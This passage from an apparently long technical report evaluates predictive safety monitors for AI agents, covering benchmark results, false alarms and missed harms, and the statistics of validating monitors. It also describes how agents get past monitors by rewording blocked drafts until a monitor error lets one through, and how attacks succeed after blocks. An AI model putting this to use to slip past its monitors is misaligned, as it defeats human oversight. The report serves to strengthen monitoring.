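SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which a monitor could not do merely by blocking many actions. But on WASP, simply showing the agent the rules produced most of the safety gain. Chen and colleagues extracted those rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so SafePred had a good description of what the tests would count as a violation, which an office writing its own privacy rules would not have.

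The main argument for predictive monitors is that they can prevent delayed harm, but the evidence for this is thin. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk, such as saving a password in plain text. The agent broke the rules in three of them without a monitor, in three with HarmonyGuard and in none with SafePred. Chance could easily produce a difference of three tasks, and SafePred's true violation rate could still plausibly be as high as 6.6% after no violations in 44 tasks. When the researchers removed the long-term forecast, compliance fell back to about 93%, again a difference of about three tasks. They acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely represent delayed harm.

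Several monitors also labeled individual steps in recorded WASP runs. SafePred labeled 90.6% of the steps correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe ones. A reactive safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, labeled 89.4% correctly and raised false alarms on 2.5% of safe steps. The comparison does not include the share of dangerous steps each monitor missed.

On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and roughly tripled the running time. HarmonyGuard took just as long, so prediction was not the only cause of the delay.

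### DreamGuard, SafeMCP and JANUS

DreamGuard avoids most of this delay because it doesn't write its forecasts in words. A language model with fixed weights converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what the agent has done so far, then predicts the next latent state. DreamGuard uses this prediction to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for signs of danger within the next few steps. It combines the first score with recent values of the second to decide whether to pass, hold or block the action. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

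The developers trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk builds up over several steps, and used safe runs from that set to set conformal thresholds. They used the same thresholds on three other test sets. The table shows the share of unsafe runs in which each monitor intervened at some point and the share of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm.

| Test set | DreamGuard: caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: caught | SafePred: false alarms |
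|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (new runs) | 96% | 4% | 37% | 44% |
| AgentDojo | 77% | 29% | 34% | 5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74% | 14% | 38% | 1% |
| ASSE-Security | 77% | 10% | 15% | 31% |

The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one mistake in each group. On the other sets, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs and its false alarms varied widely, as expected when new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

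SafePred did far worse here than in its own developers' tests. On two of the sets it flagged a larger share of the safe runs than of the unsafe ones. It is designed for agents that operate a computer screen, and a competitor ran this comparison, so the table may understate its value. Even so, a company could not have predicted these results from the 98% on WASP.

*DreamGuard* reports a live trial of a GPT-5.1 agent on 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases with imitation tools. The agent alone handled 9 unsafe cases safely and completed 49 benign tasks. With DreamGuard, it handled 35 unsafe cases safely and completed 47 benign tasks. TS-Guard, another monitor, raised the number of unsafe cases handled safely to 32, also with 47 benign tasks completed, while SafePred raised it to 20 with 35 completed. The conformal setting in this trial permitted holds on up to 60% of familiar safe runs, so the calibration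 did not guarantee that DreamGuard would lose so few benign tasks.

In one control experiment, DreamGuard calculated its scores from the current latent state instead of the predicted one. On ASSE-Security, the monitor still caught 76% of unsafe runs, but false alarms rose from 10% to 25%. The prediction step therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor on the server that supplies the agent's tools. The monitor predicts the state an action would lead to, blocks the action if that state is unsafe, and otherwise hides any tools that would be dangerous in that state. For example, it could hide an office agent's "publish" tool while a draft contains staff numbers. With a GPT-4o agent on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools, the safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.99 and the score for useful work fell from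 0.25 to 0.22. But the monitor's training data used tools from the same benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works with unfamiliar tools. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, the score for harmful behaviour was 0.19, and it rose to 0.26 without the training stage that teaches the model how states change.

The monitor in *JANUS*, called Vanguard, first writes a summary of how the run may continue and then judges the run using that summary. Across four benchmarks, it reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 40% to 7%. On AgentDojo, the only one of the four with a score for benign tasks, the agent completed as many benign tasks as without a monitor.

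### Advice compared with enforcement

Zhao and colleagues tested predictive monitoring by varying how much forecasts constrained the agent. In the setting without prediction, the agent acted alone. In the advisory setting, it could consult a world model about a proposed action but was free to ignore the answer. In the enforced setting, the monitor checked every eligible action, blocked those it judged too risky, and checked each revised proposal. By default, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

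The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-like workflows that limit which tools and files an agent may use and where information may go. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each breach of those limits, up to a cap for each type of breach. The task completion score uses the same scale and gives partial credit. The table shows safety adherence, with task completion in brackets.

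| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 (83.6) | 73.4 (84.4) | 85.1 (82.4) |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 (88.1) | 70.1 (88.2) | 72.2 (88.2) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 (85.7) | 62.5 (84.2) | 74.5 (77.3) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 (89.8) | 75.1 (83.3) | 78.3 (85.2) |

Enforcement raised safety adherence for all four agents. This supports letting monitors block actions, as SafePred and similar monitors do. The drop in task completion ranged from zero for Gemini to more than eight points for GLM. The enforced check also used about 850,000 tokens per digital task, 6.3 times as many as the agent used alone.

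The household tasks came from IS-Bench, a simulation in which an agent does chores such as cleaning a fan. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and demonstrably passed the safety checks. With enforcement, this share rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM. It fell by less than two percentage points for the other two agents.

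Small differences in these results may be due to chance. In the household advisory setting, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model, yet its share of safe successes fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. Forecasts cannot have caused that drop, although being offered the option to consult the world model may have affected the agent. Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen with world models based on two other language models and gave a separate no-prediction score for each comparison. The three no-prediction scores range from 76.8 to 78.8, even though none of those runs used a world model. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points on the digital tasks is therefore weak evidence on its own.

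The finding that Qwen became less safe with advice is more convincing, because it also occurred with both other world models. Part of the explanation may be that the agents used the advice badly. On the digital tasks, they consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations. But the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%, and it was zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

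Some agents treated a low risk score as permission. In one run, an agent asked the world model for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The model predicted no violation because the report contained no private data, so the agent filed the report. The benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. A forecast based only on a report's content can easily miss a breach of access rules.

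### High accuracy with low recall

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven language models the beginning of a recorded run and a proposed action, and asked whether a particular step would break a rule. On the digital tasks, that step could be the proposed action or any of the five steps after it. Besides accuracy, they measured recall, the share of risky steps that the model flagged.

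Accuracy often stayed high at longer horizons while recall fell, which can happen because most steps are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded steps are risky and a world model raises no false alarms. If it flags 40 of the risky steps, its accuracy is 99% and its recall is 80%. If it flags only 15, its recall drops to 30% but its accuracy is still 96.5%, so a company that looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

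The decline was uneven. Some models did better at a later step than at an earlier one, and the recall of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict agents' environments, stayed fairly stable when it judged the later step directly. Errors grow over a rollout, but a model judging the fourth step also has to guess the agent's next three actions as well as their effects. Some misses therefore occur because the model doesn't know what the agent will do, rather than because it doesn't know how the office works.

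Another measure was whether the model named at least one rule that the step broke. This score also tended to fall after the first step. If a monitor blocks a draft because of its invoice numbers when the problem is a hidden column, the agent will remove the numbers and leave the column.

The results also depended on which rules the world model received. On the household tasks, high accuracy most often hid poor recall when the model received only general safety guidance or rules extracted from other tasks. SafePred's tests avoided this problem by using rules drawn from the benchmark papers.

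### Corrupted and inverted forecasts

If a monitor makes an agent safer because its forecasts are good, corrupting the forecasts should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the enforced check on the digital tasks. In separate conditions, they deleted the explanation that came with the forecast, damaged its key words, or replaced it with filler or unrelated text. In another, called full inversion, they reversed the whole forecast, so that "risky" became "safe" and the score moved to the other side of the blocking threshold.

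| Feedback for the Qwen agent | Judgement of risk | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text as the explanation | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the unrelated text that safety gains can survive a corrupted prediction. That is true, but only the explanation was corrupted, and the original judgement of whether the action was risky remained. The result shows that blocking an action can improve safety even without a useful explanation. It also shows that explanations help the agent complete its task, since task completion fell by more than ten points without them. GLM followed the same pattern, but with Gemini both safety and task completion fell.

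Full inversion is the more revealing test because it changes the judgement too. The monitor now acts against its own world model, yet it still gets a better safety score than the normal version. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so a monitor that reverses its judgements blocks most of them and leaves the agent few chances to break a rule. Under inversion, Gemini reached a perfect safety score of 100, with a task completion of 4.7.

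A safety score can therefore improve without a good world model. Safety and task completion together are more informative than safety alone. With normal forecasts, Qwen gained 8.3 points of safety adherence and lost 1.2 points of completion, a combination that indiscriminate blocking would be unlikely to produce. GLM's result is harder to interpret because it gained 10.1 points of safety adherence but lost 8.4 points of completion.

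### When the next outcome is known

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with a real outcome. They executed each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checked the result against the available safety rules before the monitor decided. This removes the world model's error in predicting the next step.

| Agent | Safety with forecasts | Safety with sandbox results | Completion with forecasts | Completion with sandbox results |
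|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Gemini became much safer with real outcomes, so poor forecasts had probably made its monitor less effective. Qwen and GLM did not, so better forecasts of the next step would not have fixed their monitors. All three agents still committed violations. A sandbox run can't reveal harm that appears several actions later or that the available checks don't cover. An agent may also respond badly to accurate feedback.

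*JANUS* includes a similar control with a longer forecast horizon. Averaged over three benchmarks, 7.2% of attacks succeeded when Vanguard used its own summary of the future, and 5.2% succeeded when it received a summary of what really happened next. With no summary, 12.3% succeeded, although this comparison may exaggerate the benefit of forecasting because Vanguard had been trained with summaries. Against a version trained without the forecasting task, 14.9% succeeded. The forecasts clearly helped this monitor, but perfect forecasts would have stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that still succeeded.

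Agents can also fail to benefit from a perfect simulator. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks were puzzles, navigation and robot manipulation, and the researchers measured success, not safety. With the simulator available, average success fell by four to eight percentage points for six of the models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The agents often planned repeatedly without making progress. Requiring them to simulate each action first lowered performance further. An advisory monitor in an office also depends on the agent's ability to use forecasts, so a company can't assume that accurate advice will make its agent safer.

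### Controls for a credible trial

An end-to-end trial can show that a particular agent, with a particular monitor and set of rules, does less harm on the test tasks and still finishes its work. If those tasks resemble the office's own, the result is useful evidence for deployment. The trial doesn't show that the world model's forecasts are accurate, or that the benefit will remain when the company changes the agent or the publishing tool. Testers need to run the same tasks under several conditions to find out how much the forecasts contribute.

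| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The agent alone, in several repeated runs | How much the results vary by chance |
| The agent with the privacy rules but no monitor | How much the rules achieve by themselves |
| A monitor with the same language model, rules and power to block, but no forecast | How much prediction adds |
| The normal number of blocks, assigned to actions at random | How much the monitor gains by choosing the right actions |
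| Normal blocks with an irrelevant explanation | How much the advice to the agent adds |
| Real outcomes from a copy of the site in place of forecasts | How much a perfect forecast of the next step would add |

Zhao and colleagues did not include a condition that blocked actions at random. Full inversion changes both how many actions are blocked and which ones, so it can't separate the effect of blocking more actions from the effect of blocking the wrong ones. Testers should report both harm and completed work for every condition.

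These controls are expensive. If each task used as many tokens as the enforced check did on HarnessAudit, 300 tasks in a single condition would take about 255 million tokens. To save money, a company could start with the condition that has no forecast, since that comparison is the most relevant to the world model. The trial can also provide direct evidence about the world model if the monitor saves its forecasts and testers compare them with the pages that appear, as in the validation tests described earlier.

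Suppose the company gives its agent 300 reporting tasks that could expose private data. The agent alone leaks data in 60 of them. It leaks data in 6 with the full monitor and in 9 with a version that makes no forecast. Either version prevents most of the leaks, so the company has a good reason to use a monitor. But the difference of three leaks between the versions could easily be due to chance, so the trial provides almost no evidence that the world model can be trusted.

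## Evidence collected while a monitor is in use

A trial ends after a few hundred tasks, but an office monitor may check thousands of real drafts a year. If the monitor stores each forecast before the agent publishes, a script can later compare the forecast with the published page. Run-time validation consists of this comparison and a rule, set in advance, for restricting the monitor when its errors fall outside the range the company expected from testing.

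Suppose the tests on the copy of the site found wrong forecasts for 2% of text reports. The company would then expect about two wrong forecasts in the next 100 published reports. If the error rate were still 2%, six or more would occur only 1.5% of the time, so the company could suspend unsupervised publication after any batch of 100 with six or more wrong forecasts until someone finds the cause. A batch would trigger this rule 94% of the time if the true error rate had risen to 10%, but only 21% of the time if it had doubled to 4%, so the company might need several batches to notice the smaller increase.

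The rule counts wrong forecasts because they are more common than leaks and give an earlier warning. However, the comparison comes after publication, so it can protect the next draft but not the one that revealed the error.

### ModelPlex

Engineers who prove properties of trains and robots have a similar problem, because their proofs are about models. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) points out that proving a model of a bouncing ball safe does not make a car safer, even if the model is labeled "car". *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives conditions from a verified model to check while the real system runs, along with a proof that these are the right conditions.

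The main example in the ModelPlex paper is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow into the tank at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds at most m litres and now contains x, any flow up to (m − x)/ε is safe until the next decision. For a 10-litre tank that contains 8 litres, with a decision at least every 4 seconds, the limit is 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three kinds of check, shown here with illustrative figures for this tank.

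| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Does the verified model allow this command? | A flow of 0.6 litres per second could bring the tank to 10.4 litres |
| Model monitor | Can the model explain the change since the last reading? | After 4 seconds at 0.25 litres per second the tank should contain 9 litres, but the sensor shows 9.4 |
| Prediction monitor | Will the tank stay safe until the next decision if reality differs from the model by a stated amount? | A flow of 0.5 is within the limit, but the real flow may be 0.1 higher |

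If a check fails, a verified fallback takes over. A simpler monitor that only watched for an overflow would raise the alarm too late to prevent it. The prediction monitor acts earlier, but it needs a limit on how far the real tank can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that no method can guarantee safety without such a limit. The checks would still detect departures at each reading, but the fallback could then only reduce the damage. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not show the full state.

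If the real system often fails the model monitor's check, engineers should revise the model. For example, Platzer's proof about the bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground, so any real ball fails the check.

The office can copy the first two checks with a script that confirms the agent's command is one of the declared actions and compares the page with the forecast. The third check needs a bound on how wrong a forecast can be, which nobody has for a language model. Publishing each report to an internal site first, as suggested earlier, is a partial substitute.

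### Updating a robot's caution from observed errors

A learned world model comes with no proof that it is accurate, but a robot can still measure the model's errors. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses these measurements to adjust a safety filter while it runs. UNISafe, the filter described earlier, becomes cautious when the members of an ensemble disagree, but Cao and Bansal object that the members can agree on a wrong prediction.

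One robot safety filter measures its world model's prediction error at every step, as the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one an encoder infers from the new camera images. The filter uses past errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, searches within that radius for the state with the worst safety value, and judges the robot's action by that value. After a series of accurate predictions, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

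The radius is set by adaptive conformal inference. In the experiments, the target is for 20% of errors to fall outside the radius, so the filter starts from the 80th percentile of past errors. Each error outside the radius raises the percentile by 4 points, and each error inside lowers it by 1 point, so the percentile stays level when one error in five falls outside. A fixed cap on the radius, calibrated on earlier runs, keeps the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense. At the start of a run, when there are few past errors, the filter uses the full cap.

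In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle under UNISafe and the other filters. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered it away in time.

The second test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an undisturbed world model, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. The researchers then disturbed the model, for instance by feeding it old images. The new filter now had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures because it stopped the arm so often that many attempts never finished.

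Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, half of which would have missed the bin, and counted how many of those failures each filter prevented. When someone had jerked the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe prevented many failures, while the other two filters prevented few. When the world model received old images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter took about 40 of the 67 milliseconds available for each step, roughly twice as long as the others.

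The results are good evidence that measured error can reveal problems that ensemble disagreement misses. The accompanying theorem is much weaker. For a run of 300 steps with the real arm's settings, it shows with 75% confidence that the error exceeds the radius on at most about 51% of steps. It does not limit how often the robot fails, and Cao and Bansal state that the filter offers no formal safety guarantee. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can break this assumption by putting the robot in situations that the calibration runs may not contain.

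An office monitor could widen its margin after wrong forecasts in the same way. But it gets only one page per publication, while a robot gets a new image 15 times a second, often before anything has gone wrong. Like ensemble disagreement, the measured error misses anything the state description leaves out, such as a hidden column.

### Outcomes that the log never records

When the monitor blocks a draft, run-time validation cannot check the world model's prediction, because no page appears to compare it with. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this as the selective labels problem. D'Amour once helped a company evaluate an AI system on past loan decisions. If loan officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but no such record existed for loans that the officers had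 refused and the system would have approved.

Suppose the office monitor has checked 10,000 drafts, passing 9,900 and blocking 100, and staff know of three leaks among the drafts that passed. Very different monitors could have produced these same results.

| The 100 blocked drafts | False alarms | Share of harmful drafts missed |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 0 | 3 of 103, or 2.9% |
| Half harmful | 50 | 3 of 53, or 5.7% |
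| All harmless | 100 | 3 of 3, or 100% |

Without the missing outcomes, we therefore can't determine the miss rate or the number of false alarms. There may also have been more than three leaks, since some are never noticed.

The log is more useful for judging a stricter monitor than a more lenient one. A new version that would have blocked 500 of the passed drafts, including two of the leaks, would have prevented two known leaks and raised 498 more false alarms. But if a new version would have passed 40 of the blocked drafts, the number of leaks could have been anywhere from 3 to 43. A longer log of the same kind would not determine the number, as the theorem about logs described earlier implies.

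Trials on the copy of the site can provide some of the missing evidence, and a random sample of 50 blocked drafts would give a fair estimate of how many blocks were false alarms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for agents, also distinguishes rates of allowing and blocking from error rates. It notes that estimating errors requires cases with known labels or an independent judgement. Random checks of passed drafts are less useful. With three leaks in 9,900 drafts, a sample of 300 has only a 9% chance of containing any.

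The log should also record attempts separately from effects, as *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) recommends. A blocked attempt to publish staff numbers causes no leak, but it is evidence about the agent. If the log records attempts and effects alike as "violations", nobody can later work out how much harm the monitor prevented.

### How blocking changes the next proposal

The log of a guarded agent also differs from that of an unguarded one because the agent reacts to the guard. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a guardrail with formally verified rules, gives an extreme example from its medical tests. The guardrail denied patient registration in every harmless case, and most of the agent's later calls then failed because the patient did not exist. These failures were logged as further stopped calls, so judging the agent by that count would have meant blaming it for the consequences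 of one rule.

An agent sometimes recovers after a monitor blocks one of its actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened after a guardrail called AttriGuard did this. In one condition, AttriGuard blocked 13 actions that the user had not authorised, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and the user did not get the intended result in any of those runs. The samples are small, but they show why a company should follow each run to its end instead of stopping at the verdict. In the version tested, a fault also let 18 of 168 sensitive calls run without the usual check after an earlier intervention, which a log containing only verdicts would not show.

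Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that records of an unguarded agent can be insufficient for predicting how well a monitor will work. Ray compares two hypothetical agents that each make two proposals, some of which are harmful on the first attempt. The monitor gives every proposal the same score, so the score carries no information. When nobody intervenes, both agents make a harmless second proposal, and their records look identical. If the monitor blocks the first proposal, the first agent stops safely, while the second may make a new harmful proposal. Preventing all harm therefore takes one block for the first agent and two for the second, but nobody can tell from the unguarded records and the scores which agent the monitor is guarding.

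Another of Ray's invented examples shows how large the effect can be. The monitor gives 40% of first proposals a high score, and 80% of these are harmful. It gives the rest a low score, and 20% of these are harmful. If the monitor blocks a proposal, the agent makes one more, which always gets a low score. If the blocked proposal had a high score, the new one is harmful 60% of the time. The figures in the table are calculated from these probabilities.

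| Arrangement | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% |
| Monitor blocks high scores, and the agent stops after a block | 12% |
| Monitor blocks high scores, and the agent tries once more | 36% |

A company that set its threshold using unguarded records would expect 12% and get 36%. A conformal threshold set using those records has the same weakness.

A monitor can block fewer harmless proposals, at the same chance of harm, if it uses a record of what it has already blocked. In the example, a second proposal is harmful 60% of the time after the monitor blocks a high-scoring proposal and 2% of the time after it blocks a low-scoring one, although the second proposal gets the same score in both cases. Ray calculated how many harmless proposals each type of monitor blocks per run, on average, when the chance of harm is kept to 5%. A monitor that uses the record blocks 0.55, one that uses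 only the current score and step blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

Ray also tested two monitors on a small language-model agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted malicious instructions. Without a monitor, 45 of 949 attacks succeeded. The stricter monitor reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. The lighter monitor blocked 12% of calls and reduced successful attacks to 30, but this reduction could be due to chance.

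In a separate comparison, Ray ran 389 tasks with and without each monitor. For the stricter monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and 5 only with it. For the lighter one, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor as proof that blocking changes what agents do next. Some may reflect ordinary variation between runs, which a second set of runs without a monitor would measure. But a company that replayed old logs through its monitor would find none of these attacks, because the agent cannot react to the monitor in a replay.

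### Repeated proposals

In the enforced designs tested on software agents, an agent can answer a block with another proposal. If the monitor passes each harmful proposal with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.

If the monitor's miss rate is β = 0.02, the chance that it misses at least one of ten harmful proposals is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. For fifty proposals, the chance is 64%. Keeping it to 2% for ten proposals requires a miss rate of 0.2% per proposal. By the formula used earlier for test drafts, showing that the monitor meets this rate takes about 1,480 harmful drafts without a miss, compared with 149 for a rate of 2%.

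The formula's assumption of independence is a simplification. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same draft, resubmitting a draft unaltered cannot change the verdict, so doing so carries less risk than the formula implies. Revised drafts may carry more risk, since the agent changes them in response to the monitor's reasons.

A "safe" verdict can also be less reliable for a reworded draft than for a first draft. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 first drafts, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor misses 2% of harmful drafts and blocks 1% of harmless ones. It passes 2 harmful and 9,801 harmless drafts, so about one passed draft in 4,900 is harmful. It blocks 98 harmful and 99 harmless drafts. If the agent rewords all the blocked drafts without making any harmful one harmless, and the monitor's error rates stay the same, the monitor then passes about 2 harmful and 98 harmless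 drafts. About one in 50 of these passed drafts is harmful.

An agent that revises its drafts until one passes the monitor produces a sample in which the monitor's mistakes are over-represented. This problem hardly arises in ordinary engineering. A bone plate bends the same way whatever the simulation predicted, and a storm does not grow stronger because a weather model underestimates strong storms. Engineers can therefore measure a simulator's errors on a representative sample of cases and expect similar errors later if conditions stay similar.

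Some designs limit the number of attempts. *OSGuard* allows three proposals at each point in a task, then ends the run. At a 2% miss rate, there is a 5.9% chance that at least one of three harmful proposals gets through. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail gives corrective feedback up to a set number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. A limit at each point doesn't limit the total number of attempts over a long task, or over several tasks with the same aim, so the company should also count blocks by agent and by document. The human reviewer needs the earlier versions because the last draft alone may look harmless.

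### Changes that reopen the assessment

Evidence collected during use applies to the combination of agent, tools, environment and monitor that produced it. The company can decide in advance which changes to that combination require testing the monitor again.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent, or a new version of it | It proposes different actions and reacts differently to blocks | Trials with the monitor switched on, followed to the end of each task |
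| A new tool or destination | Nobody has compared forecasts of its effects with real outcomes | Trials on the copy of the site, with a hold on real use until they are complete |
| A changed environment, such as an updated publishing tool or new folder settings | The same action may have a different result | Forecast comparisons for every kind of file the change could affect |
| A retrained or replaced world model | Its errors may fall on different drafts, even if there are fewer of them | The full set of test drafts, including those the old model got right |
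| A new threshold, privacy rule or retry limit | Different drafts pass, and the agent gets different feedback | Tests of verdicts, then a trial with the agent |

Some of these changes happen without notice. A supplier may update the publishing tool, or the provider of a language model may switch to a different version under the same name. The version check described earlier will catch some of them. The rule about six wrong forecasts can catch others, but only for the kinds of draft that the monitor passes.

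Before switching to a retrained model, the company can run it in the background on live drafts without letting it block any. *Persona Guardrail* treats disagreements between a background version and the active one as cases to investigate, and warns that agreement doesn't prove the background version is right. A background run also doesn't show how the agent reacts to the new model's blocks, so the company still needs a trial in which the new model makes the decisions.

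Retraining on the company's own log is limited by the action-coverage gap described earlier, and the monitor can widen that gap by blocking actions. If the monitor has blocked every spreadsheet since the publishing tool was updated in March, the retrained model will learn about spreadsheets only from the old version of the tool, unless testers add results from the copy of the site.

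## Setting a limit on trust in a verdict

Before a company publishes anything on a "safe" verdict alone, it needs to estimate how much harm such verdicts could let through. Its tests, its declared domain and its detector of unfamiliar cases each supply part of that estimate. Combining them takes only simple arithmetic, but every step depends on an assumption that may be false.

### What 300 clean tests establish

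Suppose the monitor catches all 300 harmful text reports in the test planned earlier, and the reports are independent. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this, and one with a higher miss rate would have a smaller chance. Statisticians therefore call 1% a 95% upper limit on the miss rate. After n tests without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

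Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence describes how hard the test would have been for a bad system to pass. A 95% confidence level does not mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

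Test cases are often less independent than they look. If the testers wrote 30 reports and made ten near-copies of each, the monitor may treat all the copies of a report alike. If it does, the test amounts to 30 cases and the limit rises to 9.5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims in the worst case.

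### A worked total

Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 actions over a year, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Of the harmful actions, 950 are text reports like those in the tests. The other 50 are outside the monitor's domain, and most of them are spreadsheets.

| Harmful actions | Number | Highest share missed | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 950 | 1% | 9.5 |
| Outside the domain, no detector | 50 | 100% | 50 |
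| Outside the domain, with a detector | 50 | 20% | 10 |

Without a detector, the limit is 59.5 misses. The monitor would probably catch some of the 50 outside cases, but no test supports a lower figure, so the limit counts all 50 as misses. If a detector recognises 80% of these cases and sends them to a person who judges them correctly, only 10 get through, and the total falls to 19.5. If the monitor passes nearly all the harmless actions, about one passed action in 5,100 is harmful, compared with one in 1,700 without the detector. These are limits on the average, so there could be more misses in an unlucky year.

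The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Example of how it could fail | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of the actions are harmful | 2,000 are, in the same proportions | 39 |
| Only 50 harmful actions are outside the domain | 100 are outside and 900 inside | 29 |
| The 300 tests were independent | They were ten near-copies of 30 reports | 100 |
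| Harmful text reports in use resemble the test reports | They are harder, and the monitor misses 3% | 38.5 |
| The detector catches 80% of outside cases | It catches 68% | 25.5 |
| The person judges every held draft correctly | The person overlooks one harmful draft in five | 27.5 |
| The agent makes one attempt at each harmful action | It makes three independent attempts inside the domain | 38 |

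If the detector caught 40 of 50 unfamiliar test drafts, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. If the company used this lower figure, the detector and the monitor would each have a 95% confidence limit, but the company could be only 90% confident that both limits hold.

The assumption about the person also deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A detector that holds 5% of familiar drafts would send the person about 5,000 unnecessary cases a year, along with 40 harmful ones. Someone who judges a dozen drafts well in a test may be reading less carefully by the 4,000th.

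Without a detector, further tests on text reports would help little, because even a perfect result leaves 50 possible misses outside the domain. With the detector, the two parts of the total are nearly equal. Another 300 clean tests on text reports would reduce the total from 19.5 to 14.75, and using a detector that caught 90% instead would reduce it to 14.5.

Testing the monitor on spreadsheets would lower the total more. If spreadsheets account for 40 of the 50 outside cases, and the monitor catches all of 300 harmful spreadsheets in a test, the total would fall to 11.9. But the monitor may well fail that test. Sending every spreadsheet to the person would lower the total to 11.5 without a new test, as long as the person has time to read them.

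### Adding what the company already knows

The company usually knows something about a monitor besides its test results, such as how its developers built it. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally needs a prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible miss rate before testing, and nobody can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief about the miss rate. Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, it uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the monitor after the tests.

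Say the company is confident to degree θ that the miss rate is no higher than ε = 0.1%, and wants to claim that it is no higher than p = 1%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies the least favourable prior. When the tests produce no failures, it puts all the belief θ at exactly ε and all the doubt just above p, where a bad monitor is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n tests without a miss, confidence in the claim is at least

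θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

| Confidence before the tests, θ | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |

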